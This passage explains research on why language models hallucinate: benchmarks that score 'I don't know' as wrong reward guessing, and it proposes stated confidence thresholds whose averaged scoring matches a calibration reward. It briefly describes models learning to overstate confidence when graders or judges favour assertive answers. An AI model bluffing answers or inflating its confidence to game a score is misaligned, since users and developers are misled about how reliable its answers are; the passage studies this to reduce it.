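Changing the training reward may not be enough if developers choose between models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most tests do. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten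 popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These tests sort answers into coarse categories, as raters are suspected of doing, but they count "unsure" as "wrong".

OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of obscure facts and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

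They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose a model is 70% sure of A. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and the model should say "I don't know".

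A single threshold still gives no credit for saying 70% instead of 60%. Many thresholds together do, just as raters who round at different points can reveal a probability that no single rater does. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves a general version of this. Suppose a model states its confidence c before a program draws the threshold at random, and the program counts the answer only if c is above the threshold. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with a density of 2(1 − t), the average score for a right answer is

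∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and the average score for a wrong one is −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². This is exactly the RLCR reward, so the proposal for fairer tests and the proposal for honest training use the same scoring.

### Questions without an answer key

Scoring rules can be applied only when the correct answer is known. They work for trivia, mathematics and elections that have been decided, but not for advice on whether to change jobs. They are slow and expensive to apply to the date of an undated letter or a diagnosis that takes years to confirm. The methods above also mostly treat an answer as entirely right or wrong, while a long reply may contain twenty claims with different degrees of support.

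A model trained on checkable questions may stay honest on questions that can't be checked. The results for unfamiliar datasets support this somewhat, but those questions also had known answers, and calibration was worse on them. If the developer also trains the model on ratings of open-ended answers, a reward model that scores hedged answers lower could undo part of the scoring rule's effect.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could decide whether an answer is right when a program can't. The model would then learn to state how likely the judge is to approve its answer. If the judge overlooks errors in assertive answers, as the crowdworkers did, even a model whose predictions of the judge's approval are perfectly calibrated would overstate how likely its answers are to be correct.
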